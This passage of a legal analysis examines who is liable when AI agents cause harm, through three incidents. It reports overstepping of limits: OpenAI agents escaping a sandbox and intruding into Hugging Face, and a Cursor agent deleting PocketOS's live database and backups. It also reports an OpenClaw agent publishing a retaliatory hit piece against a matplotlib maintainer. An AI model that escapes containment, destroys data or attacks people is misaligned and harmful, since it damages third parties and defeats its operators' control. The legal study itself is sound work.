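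The State of California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. According to Stanciuc, the state wants an injunction, a fine of $2,500 per violation and an order for OpenAI to give up gains. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the state has singled out the company over a problem that other major AI firms share.

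Hugging Face could try to sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off could amount to recklessness. But under the provision they cite, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. They also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and whose conviction an appeal court upheld in 1991. Morris released that program onto the network on purpose, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* similarly questions how well Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 fits a negligent or reckless release.

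Strict liability would avoid this argument about intention, since Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused its loss. The kind of loss would still matter, because the German and British road rules don't cover purely financial loss, and most of Hugging Face's costs were probably for investigation and repair. The European Parliament's draft could cover them as economic loss if the law listed such agents as high-risk.

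Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish a full record of the agents' actions and to provide computing power worth 100 million dollars for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither. It did give Hugging Face access to its programme for security defenders. It also ran its own investigation, and Forlini estimates that the computing for it cost between four and fifteen million dollars.

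### Who knew that it was OpenAI?

Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion in detail from more than 17,000 logged actions, but the logs did not identify the agent's operator. On 16 July the company still did not know which model had carried out the actions. It considered both a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed and an unrestricted model that anyone could download. If the model was a downloaded one, there might have been no provider with any record of the attack.

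OpenAI made the link, but accounts differ on how. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity. According to California's complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Both could be true if the security team had noticed strange behaviour on OpenAI's network without knowing where it led. Either way, a firm can be the operator of an intrusion for days without knowing it.

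Victims may not know that an AI agent has entered their systems. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and however clear the law was, they could not have sued anyone if Anthropic had not searched its test records and told them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A strict liability statute would therefore need a duty to keep logs and a duty to tell the people affected. Without the duty to tell them, a careful firm that searches its records and reports what it finds would face more claims than a firm that never looks.

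State authorities can compel some disclosure. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and California did so in September. California complains that it received mostly public information and redacted documents. An ordinary claimant would probably do no better, which supports the Expert Group's proposal that courts should presume the facts that missing logs would have proved.

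### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS knew whose agent had caused the damage because it had chosen the agent itself. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April. The company was using Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, for a routine task in a separate test environment when the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host.

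The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, car rental firms use PocketOS for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and some cannot operate without it. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour crisis in which those firms had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded publicly and helped restore data within an hour. His help was not an admission of liability.

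Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* summarises the complaints against Railway. One request could erase the data and its backups without confirmation, the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and access keys had broad permissions. Railway had also been encouraging customers to use coding agents. Crane is not neutral, since PocketOS had picked both suppliers and apparently had no recent backup elsewhere. But the criticism of Railway's design does not depend on Crane's motives, because a person could have made the same mistake with the same result.

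The definitions disagree about this case far more than about Hugging Face. PocketOS is the keeper, because it used the agent for its own business and decided on its tasks. It is also the Parliament's frontend operator and Bertolini's single operator. Cursor is the obvious candidate to hold a licence or make a declaration, and to be the backend operator. Under the aviation rules, who the operator is depends on whether Cursor controlled the navigation. A programmer at PocketOS could watch the agent and stop it, but nine seconds left little time for that, and Cursor had designed the steps at which the agent should have paused. Under Rhode Island's 2025 bill, Anthropic is the defendant if its model was large enough and neither PocketOS nor Cursor could have anticipated the deletion.

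Railway supplied no part of the agent, so most definitions of "operator" exclude it. A court that applied *Bestfoods* might include it, depending on what the court treats as the dangerous operation. If the dangerous operation is running the agent, Railway is a bystander, much like cloud host Z. If it is storing and deleting customers' data, Railway managed it more closely than anyone else. A legislator who wrote a law only for operators of AI agents would be choosing the first answer without realizing it.

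### The operator's own loss

The main victim was PocketOS, which most of the definitions also treat as an operator. The Parliament's draft does not let operators claim, so PocketOS would recover nothing for its own loss under it. The revised Product Liability Directive would not help either, because it compensates only individuals. PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts with Cursor and Railway, but suppliers of standard software usually limit their liability.

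Other strict liability laws also mainly protect outsiders. The Paris Convention, for example, does not cover damage to the nuclear plant itself. The reasoning is that outsiders cannot protect themselves, while an operator can choose its equipment, negotiate terms, keep spare backups and insure its own property. This is convincing for an electricity company, but less so for a start-up that rents a coding agent by the month, which can keep backups but cannot negotiate the terms or inspect the model.

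An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose the law listed coding agents as high-risk. PocketOS loses 200,000 euros and its customers lose 500,000 between them. A court finds that PocketOS had 40 percent of the control over the risk and Cursor had 60 percent. PocketOS pays the customers 500,000 euros and recovers 300,000 from Cursor. With its own loss included, PocketOS bears 400,000 of the total 700,000 euros, or 57 percent, although it had only 40 percent of the control.

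A legislator could remove this distortion by letting an operator claim for its own loss, reduced by its own share of control. PocketOS would then recover 120,000 of its 200,000 euros and bear 280,000 in total, which matches its 40 percent share. However, suppliers would face claims from every customer whose own settings had contributed to an accident, and would raise their prices to cover them. Britain's insurer-first rule for automated cars also covers the user's own loss, unless the user's carelessness was the sole cause. An insurance policy for deployers could likewise cover their own losses but exclude, for example, companies that kept no separate backup.

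The example also assumes that Cursor remains an operator. If a court excluded Cursor because it is a producer, as it might exclude company Y in Alice's case, PocketOS would be the only firm strictly liable under the draft. It would owe its customers the whole 500,000 euros, with no automatic right to recover any of it.

### What is left for the rental firms

PocketOS's customers did not choose Cursor, Claude or Railway, and may never have heard of them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident record, lists the harm to the customers separately from the harm to the company.

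Unlike the strangers in Alice's case, the rental firms have a contract with PocketOS, so they can start with a claim under it. How much they can recover depends on whether its terms limit liability for lost data. The Parliament's draft would have been more generous, because the firms are not operators and so could claim, and because it would have invalidated any contract term that restricted their rights. They would still need to show a significant financial loss. Staff wages for weeks of retyping bookings might qualify, but a few hours of inconvenience probably would not.

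The nine seconds that gave the rental firms their claims also damaged PocketOS, so a keeper rule would direct the firms to PocketOS when it was least able to pay. For cars this seldom matters, because compulsory insurance pays even if the keeper's business has collapsed. For agents, it is a reason for having a second defendant. If Cursor were the designated operator, the rental firms could claim against an insurer unaffected by the accident, though they would first have to learn that Cursor was involved.

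The people who had booked cars are a step further away. Someone who arrived at a counter and found no reservation would have a claim against the rental firm, which would pass the cost up the chain if it could. IMDA's idea of limiting strict liability to one or two "hops" would exclude these people if the limit were one hop, and perhaps if it were two, depending on where the counting starts. Excluding them seems acceptable for a lost booking, because each traveller can claim against the rental firm and the loss is usually small.

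### A valid key and a written confession

An agent using its user's access key looks like the user to everyone else. Railway's records would presumably show that somebody with valid credentials for PocketOS's account requested the deletion. That would connect the deletion to PocketOS, but it would not show whether a programmer, a script or an agent sent the request. Only PocketOS and Cursor would have records showing that, and both may become defendants.

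Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced a list of the safety rules it had broken. News reports made much of this confession, but it would have limited value in court. A model that receives a complaint about a deletion tends to generate an apology that fits the complaint, and the text does not record what caused the deletion. If the listed rules really were in the agent's instructions, however, PocketOS and Cursor could show that somebody had tried to prevent the deletion. IMDA's discussion paper cites the incident as an example of an agent that caused harm despite safeguards.

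None of this would matter at the first stage of a strict liability claim. A rental firm would need to prove that an agent had deleted its records and who had been using the agent. Nobody disputes either fact here, but only because Crane chose to publish them. A less open company might have told its customers there had been a technical fault, and they would then have had no reason to ask whether an agent was involved.

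### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Shambaugh had no connection with the person whose agent attacked him. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation of how it began. Volunteer maintainers were receiving so many poor contributions from coding agents that matplotlib required any new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change. In February an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change, which Shambaugh rejected as a matter of routine.

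The agent answered with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and the agent later apologised. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, concluded that the account was running on OpenClaw, partly because its profile contained the crustacean symbols associated with that software. The symbols were good evidence of which software the agent used, but no evidence of who owned it. Shambaugh described the agent as "of unknown ownership" in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog.

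Someone then came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about this, headed "The Operator Came Forward". According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, this person described an agent that ran on a schedule with very little supervision and used models from several providers.

Many definitions easily fit this anonymous owner, who kept the agent on their own account, started it, used it and decided what it could access. The Parliament's draft also requires the operator to benefit from the system. An unpaid project whose agent offers free code brings no obvious profit, but a court could count the owner's interest in the result as a benefit, just as it could count Alice's place in a class.

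Rules that depend on declarations or licences don't identify an operator here. If the owner was acting privately, no one counts as Bertolini's single operator or the AI Act's deployer either. No one would be an operator for private use under the two pollution laws, unless a legislator removed their exclusions. Under Rhode Island's 2025 bill, Shambaugh could try to sue a model developer, but he would have to find out which of several models wrote the post and prove what the agent's unknown owner could have anticipated.

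### Finding the person behind an account

The agent in this case left more traces than a fully self-hosted one would, because its owner relied on other companies. GitHub would have the account's email address and probably a record of IP addresses. The model providers would have customer accounts, usually with payment details, and might be able to match the post's wording to a particular customer's requests. Payment details are normally the most useful of these records, because a bank has checked the customer's identity, while anyone can open an email account under a false name.

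Shambaugh could not demand any of this by himself. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a company to reveal the defendant's identity. Courts are cautious about this because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required a claimant to produce enough evidence to support the defamation claim before it would identify the speaker. That is a heavy burden for a volunteer with no lost income, who must meet it before he knows whether the defendant has any money. English courts can order a third party to identify a wrongdoer through a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1973 case, but the claimant normally pays the third party's costs at first.

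Without the operator's name, Shambaugh had nobody to sue as the agent's keeper. A register of agents might not have changed that, because the agent could have used an ordinary account and posed as a person.

Nobody can test the anonymous account of the agent's behaviour either. The owner may have given the agent almost no instructions, or may have encouraged the attack and blamed the software afterwards. In a case about fault, the central question would be which of these happened. Under strict liability it would not matter, because the owner would have to pay either way. Shambaugh would benefit from that only if someone identified the owner and the law covered his kind of harm.

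### Harm to reputation

Few strict liability statutes would cover the harm to Shambaugh. The laws on cars and aircraft do not, and the Parliament's draft covers immaterial harm only if it leads to a verifiable economic loss. Shambaugh maintains matplotlib without pay, so the attack cost him no wages there. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes what happened to him as "agentic cyberbullying" and notes the tremendous harm to his privacy. A court could not easily verify a monetary value for either the bullying or the loss of privacy.

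He would have to sue for defamation, which has its own history of liability without fault. *Hulton v Jones* (1910) concerned an English newspaper that had invented a character called Artemus Jones for a humorous article. A real barrister of that name sued, and the House of Lords upheld his damages even though the writer and editor said they had never heard of him. Since 1974, American law has required private people who sue over a matter of public concern to prove at least carelessness. The owner of an agent that attacked someone on its own initiative might have a good defence in the United States, unless letting the agent publish unsupervised was itself careless.

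The German ruling against Google over its AI search summaries is closer to this case than to Alice's, because both concern published words. But Google published the summaries on its own website, under its own name. Shambaugh's attacker was anonymous, and American law generally protects platforms like GitHub from claims over what their users post.

Much of the attack may not have been defamatory. Under American law a defamatory statement must be a false assertion of fact, and an accusation of prejudice or hypocrisy often counts as opinion. A human blogger could lawfully have published many of the same sentences. A statute that made people strictly liable for every hurtful article their agents wrote would restrict criticism written with AI more tightly than criticism people typed themselves. It would be safer to keep the ordinary test of what is defamatory and use strict liability only to decide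 who answers for the agent's words.

Coverage of the incident harmed Shambaugh a second time. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, media reports attributed quotations to him that an AI system had made up. He could at least identify the publisher and ask for a correction. The platform could take down the agent's post without knowing who owned the agent, and a victim who wants his name cleared may value that more than a claim for damages.
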